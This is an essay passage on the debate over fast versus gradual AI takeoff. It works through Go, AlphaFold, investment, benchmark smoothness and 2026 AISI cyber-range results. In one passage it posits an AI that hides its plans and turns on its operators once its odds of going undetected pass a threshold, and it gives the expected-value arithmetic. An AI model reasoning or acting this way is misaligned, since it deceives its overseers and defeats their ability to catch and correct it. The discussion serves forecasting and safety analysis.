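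In Christiano and colleagues, Christiano estimated the size of the jump in Go while talking with Yudkowsky. In his first attempt, he measured strength in stones, the handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best played like strong amateurs. The first version of AlphaGo came about four years later and was four to five stones stronger, with one stone due to more computing power during play, so progress was roughly at the old rate. Its successor, which Christiano calls AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones. He put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of those to computing power, and granted that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

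Yudkowsky suspected that the unit had been chosen in hindsight to make the result seem predictable, and he thought that going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano pointed out that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He then repeated the calculation in Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and by DeepMind's figures AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates differences between very strong programs, which left seven to nine. He later raised his overall guess to "probably 10 years ahead" and agreed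 that this was a lot more than five.

A week earlier, Christiano had called the jump "more like a few years". AI Impacts calls jumps of more than ten years rare, so the final estimate from the leading defender of gradual progress puts Go at the edge of that category. The correction is consistent with his explanation, since he never claimed that neglected fields progress smoothly. But it makes the explanation more important, because it shows that one well-funded team can gain about a decade in an area that others have neglected. Christiano accepts this, and told Yudkowsky that if the task of using AI to improve AI turned out to be like AlphaZero, progress "would happen extremely fast".

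AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol also surprised superforecasters, people with unusually good records on forecasting questions, who had given it about a 20% chance, according to Yudkowsky. He did not disagree with them at the time, though he grew nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend buy his way out of a bet. He does not recall anyone in AI announcing a year beforehand that a program would soon beat the best Go players. A graph that makes an event look normal afterwards isn't much use to competitors if nobody acted on it beforehand.

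AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for Christiano. Academic groups had competed on this problem since the 1990s, so it was not neglected as Go was. Yudkowsky says the program's accuracy shocked the field even after the first AlphaFold had done so, and that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing pieces into one complicated system. Christiano answered that he did not know how large the community working on the problem was, and guessed that the economic value of the result was fairly small. That reply supports a forecast about economic value better than one about capability, because dozens of groups had been looking for a better method and one found it well ahead of the rest. However, the academic groups had small budgets, and Christiano could reasonably say that a large company entering a field of university laboratories repeats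 the AlphaGo case on a larger scale.

### A different paradigm

By the mid-2020s the largest AI companies were all building large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. This led to a more specific version of the objection, that language models might never become AGI but an approach these companies were not pursuing might.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes up this possibility in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He recalls a scenario that people often discussed ten or twenty years earlier, especially under Yudkowsky's influence. A small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to vastly superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power, while the rest of the world looks much as it does today. Byrnes calls this a "brain in a box in a basement" and defends a version in which the system does not descend from today's language models.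 If he is right, the billions that companies spend on language models are weak evidence of how close anyone is to AGI.

One reply is that if a much more powerful approach existed, somebody would have found it already. Byrnes attributes this style of reply to Christiano. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo bat", a baseball bat with an unusual shape that caught on in 2025.

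The bat is the better example because professional baseball teams compete fiercely and have plenty of money, and the better shape needed no new science. It shows that people with every reason to look for a useful idea can overlook it for decades. But a team that adopts the better bat wins only slightly more often. Neither example shows people overlooking an idea that would have multiplied what they could do, and the larger the possible gain, the more people should be looking for it. The examples do show that the reply gives only a probability, since a better approach may exist even though nobody has found one so far.

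Christiano had given other reasons for doubt in 2021. He thought a technique that was the key to general problem-solving would probably also help with the things people already do with machine learning. Somebody would then adopt it for commercial reasons, and it would stop being obscure. He also saw deep learning, the training of large neural networks, becoming more predictable as it grew. Early prototypes such as AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had changed opinions very quickly, but developers could increasingly match more recent innovations by making an existing model modestly larger. A new approach would have to be an exception to this pattern, and it would probably perform worse at first than the mature systems it eventually replaced.

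The industry's size may not prevent a surprise and could make one larger. Suppose five researchers have a new approach that nobody has tested on more than $1 million of computing power. They get a striking result, and a company gives them $1 billion of computing power that it had bought for language models. Total spending on AI has not changed, but spending on this approach has risen a thousandfold in one step. Christiano grants that a sudden leap in total AI spending would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a sudden leap in spending on one approach, even if total spending changes smoothly.

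How much this would matter depends on whether the researchers publish. If they do, every large company can switch its chips to the new approach at about the same time. The best system might improve abruptly, but several companies' systems would improve with it. If the researchers keep the result to themselves, or one company buys them out, one group could jump ahead of all the others.

### What the size of the investment shows

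In 2021 Christiano forecast that the industry would invest trillions of dollars in AI, mainly in the hope of future profit, and that revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would grow rapidly only where AI could earn huge profits without regulators stopping it. Bitcoin had made such profits and so attracted enormous amounts of electricity and hardware, but he expected houses, medicines and aeroplanes to stay beyond the reach of modest improvements in cleverness. Christiano thought there was plenty of room elsewhere, in factories, robots, mining equipment, solar panels and the many things that go into a data centre.

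In Christiano and colleagues, Christiano described a world in which Google invests $100 billion in training a single model, a figure he considered only slightly high. He put total spending on the way to transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, at around $10 trillion. Yudkowsky said that once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to lean weakly towards Christiano's view. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence, since it was perhaps twenty times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano said that slow growth of the AI industry would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and that he considers a fast takeoff significantly more likely the smaller total spending turns out to be.

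The largest technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in computing for AI. This counts in Christiano's favour, since Yudkowsky had doubted that AI could attract such sums before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

Growing investment is weaker evidence that competitors are on the right path. Yudkowsky made that distinction before the money arrived, saying that there could be a trillion dollars in what looks like AI research while the decisive system is "a weird prototype off to one side". Christiano believes that as investment grows, so does agreement about the roadmap, and that more people see it more clearly every year. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been imagining a roadmap to AGI at all. The spending figures would look the same whether or not the roadmap is right. If it is right, agreement about it makes progress smooth, because everybody is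 competing to take the next step. If it is wrong, the same agreement draws money and researchers away from the alternatives and leaves them little explored.

### Leads on a shared path

Even if every company knows the right path and is on it, one can still be well ahead, as TSMC and Intel each were in chipmaking. Yudkowsky also suggested that Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, were a significant jump over Nvidia's graphics chips. If AGI depended heavily on some specialised technology of this kind, he suggested, a jump there could matter even while everything else moved smoothly. Christiano thought the TPUs were about the same as Nvidia's chips and probably a bit worse, which he took as a sign that Google had caught up very quickly and that Nvidia's markup would not last.

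He was willing to bet that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies that benefit from AI, and proposed TSMC as the comparison. He disclosed that he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his other chip shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. He would have lost the new bet by much more, because Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's in the following years. Nvidia also remained the dominant seller of AI chips, so its lead lasted even after everybody could see how valuable it was.

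Nvidia's lead did not require a discontinuity in chip performance, and a lead in AI would not require one either. Suppose two laboratories follow the same capability curve, and one is two months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(2/12), or about 1.12. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 4, even though the follower is working just as hard and is still only two months behind.

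Christiano himself expects the doubling time to shrink. In a simplified version of his forecast, where AI systems take over AI research from people, AI output doubles once a year for several years, then in six months, then in three, and so on. The advantage of a constant two-month lead grows as follows:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage from a two-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.12 times |
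| 6 months | 1.26 times |
| 3 months | 1.59 times |
| 1 month | 4 times |

The frontier never jumps in this table. The capability of the world's best system follows a smooth curve that bends upwards, as the gradual forecast predicts, and the second laboratory's curve has the same shape two months later. To stay as close to the leader in capability as it was when capability doubled once a year, the follower would have to cut its delay from two months to five days by the time capability doubled every month. Copying might make that possible if the leader sells access to its best system or publishes its methods. A leader that keeps its best system for its own research gives competitors much less to copy, and if the system speeds up that research, the delay could grow beyond two months.

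## Whether the dangerous capability is the one developers compete on

Even if every leading company is on the right path and none is far ahead, they compete chiefly on revenue and test scores. Competition is a reason to expect small steps only in what developers are trying to improve. An AI system becomes dangerous through abilities such as hiding its plans, breaking into computer networks or doing AI research without help, and customers don't pay for all of these. Yudkowsky's first reply to Christiano is that revenue and test scores could rise smoothly while one of these abilities jumps.

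### From technology to effect

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky doubts that better technology smoothly produces better thinking, or that better thinking smoothly produces larger effects on the world. An earlier system could nearly match a later one in technology but have much less ability, or nearly match it in ability but have much less effect.

Suppose a powerful AI depends on 20 critical insights and an earlier system has 19 of them. The earlier system's share of the powerful AI's ability depends on how the insights combine. If each adds an equal amount, the earlier system has 95% of the ability. If each doubles performance, it has half. If the 19 insights need the missing one to work together, it may have almost none. Bitcoin seems to be an example of the last case, since a digital currency is useless if people can spend the same coin twice, however good its other features are.

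The doubling case is consistent with Christiano's view. If the field finds one such insight a year, the system with 19 insights is a year behind the system with 20, and a year's progress is a small step by AI Impacts' standard. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if the last insight is worth far more than the earlier ones.

A system with 95% of another's ability may have much less than 95% of its effect. Shoppers choose the shop they like best, so a company with a slightly worse website and slightly slower delivery than Amazon may get a small fraction of its sales. DeepMind's protein programs show that programs with similar technology can differ in usefulness, and that a more useful program may still not change the world much. Yudkowsky says that AlphaFold anticipated AlphaFold 2's technology, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out a protein's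 shape. In 2021 he thought neither program had changed the world much, because designing a vaccine already took only a day and almost all the delay came afterwards.

In his most worrying example, an AI could act against its operators while hiding 95% of what its actions meant. It does not act, because it expects the operators to catch it. A later version that can hide everything does act, perhaps only hours after the first version existed.

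For example, suppose an AI values continuing to work quietly at 100, acting undetected at 110, and getting caught at zero. It gains from acting only if its chance of going undetected is above 100/110, or about 91%. If better technology raises that chance from 80% to 90%, the AI's behaviour stays the same, but a further rise to 95% leads it to act. The operators see the AI behave well throughout the first improvement and may find this reassuring.

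An AI that expects its operators to replace it next week has less to lose by misbehaving, so it would try at a lower chance of success. If developers run many systems with different aims and prospects, some should misbehave early and clumsily, which would warn people. That warning would be absent only if the systems were alike or all patient.

Human operators could also hide an ability. Yudkowsky imagines a company whose AI can design tiny factories that build things molecule by molecule, but not well enough to protect the world from other people's AI. Revealing the designs would attract unwelcome attention, so the company would keep quiet and wait. Nobody outside would see the weaker version, even though it had existed for some time.

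Yudkowsky offers these stories as possibilities rather than predictions. In each, a precursor has most of the technology but little of the effect. He is right that having most of the technology doesn't guarantee having most of the effect. But Christiano claims only that gradual progress is likely, so a few possible exceptions do not refute him. Exceptions would have to be common, or there would have to be some reason to expect AI to be one of them.

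### Whether revenue gives warning

Christiano uses money as a measure because it applies to almost any ability. If an AI can do something important, somebody should pay for it, so revenue should rise as the ability grows. Yudkowsky thinks regulation breaks this connection, so even if ability grew steadily, he would expect moderately capable AI to earn little compared with what it could do.

He argues that an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save 23 hours in a process that takes years, most of it spent waiting for permission to sell. He expects similar barriers for aeroplanes and houses. He writes that the economy "only rewards amounts of cleverness large enough to bypass bureaucratic structures". A slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier private digital currency, would have earned nothing because e-gold was already illegal. Making money took something as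 hard to stop as Bitcoin.

Self-driving cars are his main example in Christiano and colleagues. He says a car that can handle 99% of road situations is almost worthless because nobody will allow it in ordinary traffic. He thinks a different society would have built new cities for such cars, with fences to keep everything else off the roads, and would have profited from them years ago. He expects that a company with a world-ending AI could also build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

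Christiano answered that self-driving cars would probably be in wide use by then, so the question was whether their owners could install the improvement. He also argued more broadly that if an AI that could end the world may appear from nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear from nowhere too. They have not, and he takes this as evidence that abilities do not usually jump.

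Cotra pointed to lightly regulated industries that do not deal directly with the public, such as computer hardware, software, manufacturing and shipping. Google was already using AI to share work among its chips, and programmers had started using Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Yudkowsky replied that sharing work among chips more efficiently can only save so much. He thought Codex could matter far more, but he suspected that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he said he could well be wrong about that.

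Christiano expects growth to begin with factories and data centres, so he thought houses and hospitals were beside the point. By the time AI takes over AI research, he thinks, computing hardware and software, including research on them, will probably make up 10 to 20% of the economy. Yudkowsky partly agreed with this focus. If chip production were 2.5% of world output and AI helped it quadruple, he said, that would seem much more like part of a runaway process. By his figures, world output would rise by less than a tenth, so someone who looked only at the total might miss the change.

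Regulation can therefore hide much of what AI could do for medicine or housing, but it hides much less of what AI does for software and chips. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex or artificial companions. Customers can start using a coding system right away, and coding is close to the work of building AI. Revenue from coding tools should therefore be a better indicator of the ability to improve AI than revenue from robot surgeons, although a company can still keep its best system for its own engineers.

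Christiano said his main update from the first conversation was that Yudkowsky did not expect anybody to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. Revenue had been the only general way to judge whether an ability was important without arguing about each case. If revenue will look smooth until the end on both views, watching it cannot settle which is right.

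### Christiano's answers

Christiano argues that dangerous and profitable abilities come from the same technology, which is also why he doubts that a key technique could stay obscure. A technique that makes a system better at planning an attack should also make it better at planning a software project, and companies will pay for that.

Yudkowsky objected that the decisive technology might begin with no big jump on existing tasks, then generalize to some unpopular task on which it improved much faster. Test scores would then look ordinary while the new ability grew. He asked whether the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had made the graphs of AI progress jump. Christiano thought it had not. He said that transformers had helped significantly with the tasks of the time, though not hugely compared with building larger models, and that they were invented before people tested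 AI on the tasks where transformers help a lot.

Both sides can use this example. The measured gain was modest, as Christiano expects, but nobody was tracking the tasks with the largest gains. A test invented after a system can already pass it will never show that system failing.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar exchange about OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3. Yudkowsky asked how Christiano would measure the progress between them, and whether any such measure would capture the change in quality that many people said they felt. Christiano wanted to discuss a particular application, and noted that GPT-3 had cost a hundred times as much. Naming an application helps because a feeling that something has changed cannot be compared with a trend unless somebody says what the system can now do. But it also means choosing a task that somebody already cares about, and Christiano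 expects smooth progress on such tasks.

Christiano has a stronger answer for the capability that worries Yudkowsky most, an AI's ability to improve AI. He expects companies to work hard on it for its own sake because it is enormously valuable. When Yudkowsky asked what he meant by AGI technology, Christiano said it should at least include using AI to automate AI research. He forecasts that companies like Google will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on this. Few people would have to adopt the technology, since a handful of very large companies could do it among themselves.

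Christiano expects a point at which people and AI together make AI progress twice as fast as people alone would. Yudkowsky asked whether the publishing of papers had to speed up too, and whether one slow journal editor could prevent the forecast from ever coming true. Christiano said he meant the total output of the field, including all the delays that occur in practice. If a human gatekeeper held the whole process back permanently, his forecast would have been wrong.

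Christiano's answer could fail if the gain from automation stays small for a long time because people remain the slowest part of the process, and then becomes very large when a system no longer needs them. He replies that companies have every reason to remove such delays one at a time. Yudkowsky imagines a "weird powerful prototype" that nobody had used to automate research, either because earlier versions were not useful for that purpose or because large companies had not adopted them.

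### A day, a month and a graph

Christiano has argued that an AI that could run away (improve itself explosively) in a day would have been preceded by AIs that needed longer. In work with colleagues, he proposes measuring how long a given AI would take to run away without human help. He thinks this time falls smoothly as AI improves, and guessed that it halves each year.

At that rate, going from a system that needs a month to one that needs a day would take about five years (30 days, 15, 7.5, 3.75, 1.9, 0.9). The system that needs a month would have run away, or severely frightened everyone, long before the system that needs a day arrived. People would notice even the earlier systems that needed a year or two, because those systems would be contributing to AI research at roughly a human pace.

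Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to run away in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but he disputed that the gap would be more than two years. If the faster system arrived only a month later, the slower one would be a twenty-fourth of the way through its two-year process, and the faster one would overtake it almost at once. The events would happen in the order Christiano predicts, but nobody would benefit from the delay.

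The argument therefore depends on how quickly the time falls, and neither man had data on that. Christiano also thinks nobody would build the systems on the early part of the graph, because each would be a big engineering project and the result would be too slow to be useful. He expects people to start when AI can do the research about as fast as they can. If the engineering takes long enough, the first system anyone builds could already be well down the curve. Christiano would have to answer that the profits will attract somebody early, which depends on how well competitors see what is valuable.

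### Passing the human level

Danger might also arrive suddenly because AI surpasses people at a particular moment. AI Impacts calls this payoff threshold the human-competition threshold. This is a reason to expect a jump from AI in particular, since a new technology rarely overtakes something as widespread and important as people.

AI Impacts replies that there is no single moment when AI overtakes humans. If AI becomes better than the staff at five of an office's 100 tasks each year, its value to the office grows for twenty years without any sudden change. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if humans turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters everywhere.

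AI Impacts mentions in passing that this reply fails if the office must hire either a person or a machine for the whole job. In that case, the office could not use the AI until it was good enough at all 100 tasks, and it would then get the benefit of all of them at once.

AI Impacts discusses a related argument called "uneven skills". A machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job, so by the time it is adequate at its worst skill, it may be far better than people at others. For instance, when self-driving cars become safe enough for the road, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety might leap. AI Impacts answers that people can usually combine a new technology with human work, as drivers already do when they use computers to navigate. It grants that this does not work for every skill. A computer may react much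 faster than a driver, but the driver cannot use that speed if the computer cannot steer safely.

How gradually the danger from AI grows depends largely on whether a person can do what the AI can't. A criminal whose AI can do most of a cyberattack can do the rest by hand, so the harm grows gradually with the AI's share of the work. An AI acting against its own developers has nobody to do the parts it can't, so it must be good enough at every part of its plan.

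### How smooth benchmark curves are

Smooth improvement in benchmark scores is among the main evidence that AI improves gradually. Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues that researchers partly cause this smoothness. His example is ImageNet, which tests whether a program can identify what is in a photograph. The best score improved fairly smoothly for years, although relatively few advances, some of them large, seem to have been responsible.

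Removing batch normalization would make a modern system perform much worse, even if engineers readjusted everything else. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. An error means that the right answer was not among the program's five best guesses. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably kept working until they held the record and then stopped. Other teams made the rest of the gain with the same idea over a series of later papers.

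Publishing as soon as a method beats the record could hide a large step. For example, a new idea might be able to cut errors from 5% to 3% with a year's work, but its inventors publish as soon as they reach 4.8%. Five other teams then use the idea to take the record to 4.5%, 4.1%, 3.7%, 3.3% and 3%. A graph would show six modest steps, all due to one idea. Greenblatt concludes that smooth benchmarks are a poor guide to a future in which much more money is at stake and the incentives may be different. A company that expected its next system to be worth a trillion dollars might not stop to publish when it was barely ahead.

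His evidence is thin, as he partly admits. He wrote the post quickly, he infers the researchers' motives from one small improvement, and he says that residual networks, another of the large advances, do seem to have beaten the record by a wide margin. Growing computing power also accounts for part of the smooth curve.

One commenter objected that a benchmark can show little further improvement when a program is already right more than 90% of the time and some of the test's own answers are wrong. Real progress may then appear on other tasks. This explains the small gain without appealing to motives, but it equally weakens the benchmark as evidence for gradual progress.

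Another commenter thought the incentives that produced smooth benchmarks will be much the same before AGI, when he expects a great many people to be trying hard for tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology. On that view, researchers' incentives are a reason to expect smooth progress, and the smoothness is not artificial. Someone replied that researchers do seem to explore possible discoveries efficiently in most heavily funded fields, but doubted that this carries over easily to AI, where a simple and powerful idea could still turn up late.

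Christiano's account of progress fits Greenblatt's mechanism well. He told Yudkowsky that usefulness would rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". A developer that holds systems back will show larger steps from the same underlying progress. Benchmarks can instead overstate a model's ability, because a developer can train it on material that closely resembles a test.

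### Hacking in 2026

Cyberattack is a good test of the disagreement because the ability is plainly dangerous and outsiders measure it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has estimated how quickly models are getting better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Its May 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, came after a sharp rise in that ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trends AISI had estimated.

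A result above the trend is not necessarily a jump of the size that AI Impacts calls rare. METR, a research organisation, measures general AI ability by the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and AISI put the doubling time of that measure at 4.2 months. If hacking improved at about that pace, a model four times better than the trend predicted would be two doublings ahead, or a little over eight months. A jump of ten years would take more than 28 doublings, a factor of several hundred million. A model could therefore alarm everybody who tests it and still fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold.

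AISI also tested models on a cyber range, a practice network for rehearsing attacks. The attack has 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, completed 16 of them on average. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 tries.

Steady improvement at single steps can produce a sudden change in the chance of finishing the attack. If all 32 steps are equally hard and the attack ends at the first failure, the chance of finishing is the chance of success at one step raised to the 32nd power. In this example, each generation of models also fails at a step half as often as the one before.

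| Chance of failing at each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

The average number of steps grows by between four and seven with each generation. Over the same period, the share of attacks completed rises from almost none to two in three. Completed attacks alone would show almost no change for two generations and then a rapid rise, which could have been predicted from the growth in steps.

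In the simplified version, a model that averages 16 steps finishes about one attempt in five, but no model before Mythos Preview had finished the real range, probably because some of its later steps are much harder than the earlier ones. In the extreme case, step 17 alone would stop every model. A model that was perfect at every other step would average 16 steps and never finish, but it would always finish once it learned step 17. Step counts would then give very little warning, because they would stay at 16 while the model improved at the later steps.

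Yudkowsky can cite the range as a small example of the gap between technology and effect, since Opus 4.6 completed half the steps but none of the attacks. Christiano can answer that the earlier model was already a serious tool, because a skilled attacker could have used it for the first half and done the difficult steps by hand. He can also point out that two rival companies exceeded the trend at around the same time, which would not happen if the gains came from one group's secret.

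It also matters whether Anthropic was trying to make Mythos Preview good at hacking. AISI's tests cannot show this, because they measure only what a model can do. If Anthropic trained the model for cyberattack, then an optimized metric rose faster than its trend, which counts somewhat against the claim that such metrics move predictably. If the skill was a by-product of training for ordinary programming, the argument from competition gave no direct basis for predicting it, and Yudkowsky's warning about abilities that nobody is aiming at fits the case well. Christiano's point about shared technology would still apply, since finding flaws to repair them takes much of the same skill as finding flaws to exploit them, and companies compete hard to sell the first. But competition over programming keeps progress in hacking smooth only if the two improve at similar rates, and a model can become good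 at finding flaws some time before it can complete 32 steps in sequence.

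## Whether a single insight or threshold can unlock generality

Even if every leading developer works directly on general capability and can measure it well, competition will produce gradual progress only if small improvements are possible. Yudkowsky thinks that a fairly small addition could turn a collection of narrow skills into general skill. If nobody can build a halfway version, the capability of even the world's best system could jump when someone finds that addition.

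Some people who expect such a leap think one simple algorithm accounts for most of intelligence. Others expect a threshold of universality, above which a system can keep learning until it reaches any level of skill, or think that understanding "clicks" because facts about the world explain one another. Yudkowsky also treats self-improvement as a threshold, and in Yudkowsky and Christiano he suggests that the AI that ends the world may simply be the first whose abilities grow well with more computing power. Christiano called these models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them. They could not settle on a bet, partly because Yudkowsky expects the world to end soon after the decisive threshold, perhaps within six months of his being proved right.

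### One simple algorithm

AI Impacts gives the simplest version of the argument. People may discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps one. If the technology is also valuable, each step should be a huge advance on some metric that matters. Intelligence might be such a technology.

AI Impacts lists three reasons why people suspect that a single insight or threshold could unlock generality. Evolution found intelligence relatively quickly. The mental moves needed to play Go, plus the ability to navigate many different subjects, may be nearly all that most intellectual work requires. And deep learning may already be the right algorithm, so that developers need only more hardware and some adjustment.

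If a single algorithm can unlock generality and nobody has found it yet, its discovery could bring a jump. If developers already have it, they are mostly waiting for enough computing power, and AI Impacts notes that people would traditionally expect that to give continuous progress. Somebody who expects a jump from one algorithm therefore has to believe that it exists and that nobody has found it. The second belief has become harder to hold because deep learning has improved so much with scale since 2018, although something important could still be missing.

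AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. Simple inventions may be more likely to jump than complicated ones, but any one of them would still be unlikely to do so. For example, if 1% of all technologies have a large jump and simple ones jump ten times as often, 90% of simple technologies would still progress without one. If intelligence is simpler than anything people have invented so far, past inventions are a poor guide, but anyone arguing this needs a strong reason to think intelligence is that simple. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling given such a reason and evidence that very simple innovations cause jumps its own search missed.

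This reply relies on examples of simple inventions, but the argument is about inventions that are both simple and enormously valuable, which are much rarer. Wheels on suitcases were simple but did not change the world. Besides the suitcases and the baseball bat, *Foom & Doom 1* lists the original Bitcoin and, "arguably", nuclear chain reactions as sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier. The chain reaction is a simple idea with vast effects, and it did bring a jump. There are too few comparable inventions to say with confidence how often they bring one.

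### Key insights in AI so far

A key insight is a single idea without which a capability is out of reach and with which it comes quickly. Christiano calls it "secret sauce". He does not think technologies have commonly depended on one. He considers past applications of AI the closest analogies to AGI, and he thinks they have depended on key insights relatively little. He asked people who expect a fast takeoff for their best historical examples.

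Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2 in his answer. But he credits its success to DeepMind's skill in combining many existing pieces, which implies that no single idea unlocked the result. AlphaFold 2 therefore supports the claim that a frontier can jump, but it is weak evidence that one insight is enough to cause a jump.

Christiano accepts that one trick, such as batch normalization, can transform an individual project, but he expects the leading projects to know such tricks already. In his exchange with Yudkowsky about Codex, he said that whether a new kind of system causes a discontinuity depends mainly on whether somebody builds the first version before or after it would be "a really really big deal". He thinks people usually build it somewhat before that point.

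Whether a necessary insight causes a jump in capability can depend on when somebody finds it. Suppose that AGI is impossible without a certain insight, and that with it a system's ability is proportional to its computing power, which doubles every year. If somebody finds the insight when the available computing power gives a sixteenth of human ability, AI takes four years to reach the human level. If nobody finds it until eight years later, the first version has sixteen times human ability.

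AI Impacts also considers whether spare hardware could cause a jump. Searching for a good AI design probably takes more computing power than training one system of that design, and training takes more than running it, so developers who find a good design could train it quickly and run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts answers, as it does about copying in general, that this causes no jump unless the first successful design was already much better than what came before. In the example, the first successful design is much better when the insight comes late.

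Christiano would answer that a valuable insight is unlikely to come eight years late when many people are looking for it. But an early discovery doesn't guarantee four years of warning. Yudkowsky expects an exciting result to attract a lot of computing power at once. If a company gives the new system a hundred times more than its inventors had, or between six and seven doublings, the system goes from a sixteenth of human ability to about six times human ability as soon as the company can train it.

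### Transformers as a test

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the obvious candidate for a key insight in modern AI, and Yudkowsky calls it the key to text prediction. If one idea could cause a jump in frontier capability, the transformer should have produced one that is visible in graphs of AI progress.

Christiano had little data to support his opinion that the graphs had not jumped. He had first asked whether graphs of a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, against its size would look distinctive as a system reached the "real core of generality". He had only one such graph in mind, and he said his answer about transformers was partly a prediction of what other graphs would show. The exchange therefore did not settle the question.

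Readers of the transcript argued about GPT-3, a large transformer OpenAI released in 2020. One reader, Matthew Barnett, had collected scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. He thought GPT-3 was a discontinuity, but "not a very shocking one", since ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two.

Another commenter, gwern, answered that GPT-3 mattered because it showed that models kept improving with size when many people had dismissed the approach, and because it could do new things, such as learn a task from a few examples in its instructions. He said the score had nothing to do with its importance, and asked who had predicted in 2018 that these abilities would appear at particular model sizes. Barnett replied that a missing prediction counts against a theory only if its supporters had predicted something else. His reply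 is fair, but it also means the smooth curve of scores had given nobody much information about which abilities to expect.

A third commenter, Edouard Harris, suggested how an ability can appear suddenly even if the underlying curve is smooth. A model's skill at arithmetic may rise continuously but steeply with its size, and developers do not train a model of every size. One large increase in size can then take a system from almost no skill to halfway up the curve, which he thought had happened with GPT-3. Christiano had noted that GPT-3 cost a hundred times as much as its predecessor. If OpenAI had released a model at each doubling of the cost, there would have been about six in between, and some of them would presumably have been mediocre at arithmetic.

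GPT-3's design closely resembled GPT-2's, so it is better evidence about the effect of a large increase in size than about the effect of a new idea. The transformer is weak evidence for both sides, because it was a single published idea that changed the field but probably did not break the trends people were tracking.

### A threshold of universality

Christiano describes the intuition behind a universality threshold as a mistaken picture of AI. In this picture, a weak AI is like a person with a handicap that shrinks as the technology improves. Once the handicap is gone, the AI can learn anything a person can. Today's AI can't, so it must cross a threshold at some point, and people who hold this picture expect the takeoff there.

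Christiano answers that designers will build universality into AI early, in a slow or expensive form, rather than approach it gradually as if repairing a damaged person. This assumes that accepting a slower or more expensive system is enough to get universality. If universality requires a key insight that nobody has, no sacrifice of speed or money will produce it. He acknowledges that the argument then depends on whether such an insight exists, which he doubts.

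AI Impacts examined the stronger claim that AGI is unusually hard to build in a poor but working form, just as half of a word processor is no use for writing a letter. It did not understand the basis for this claim well enough to explain it, but it offered a counterexample. If an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people are a working, inferior version. People also reached their level of intelligence without immediately going far beyond it. AI Impacts adds that the usual explanation is hardware, which weakens the comparison because developers can add computing power to an AI far more easily than anyone can enlarge a brain.

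Yudkowsky finds it "very plausibly true" that the first universal AI will be weaker than a person, but he denies that this makes the takeoff slow. Christiano's forecast requires an AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to end the world. That AI must also arrive about four years before one that could end the world. A weak first system does not guarantee this four-year gap, and another company could build a more deeply general system during it. Competition would then shorten the intermediate stage, although the case for gradual progress relies on competition to create it.

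A universal AI could also be weak at learning new things but very strong at other things. When human ancestors first began to think in a general way, they could not write computer programs, do long calculations without error or inspect their own brains, but an AI might do all three from the start. Yudkowsky adds that its builders could connect it to a system that becomes superhuman at Go after a day of playing against itself.

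These extra skills can support either side of the argument. If earlier systems already had them, people would have been using those systems and supplying the general judgment themselves, so universality would add less than it seems to. For example, a programmer can decide which program to write and have a coding system write it. But the person limits how fast the two can work. A system that supplied its own judgment could use its other skills thousands of times a day without waiting for a person, so the change might be large even if its judgment were poor.

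### Understanding that clicks

Christiano considered the possibility that understanding goes from "not understanding much" to "understanding basically everything" because everything is entangled with everything else. He said he did not yet understand the argument and was unsure whether it had any merit.

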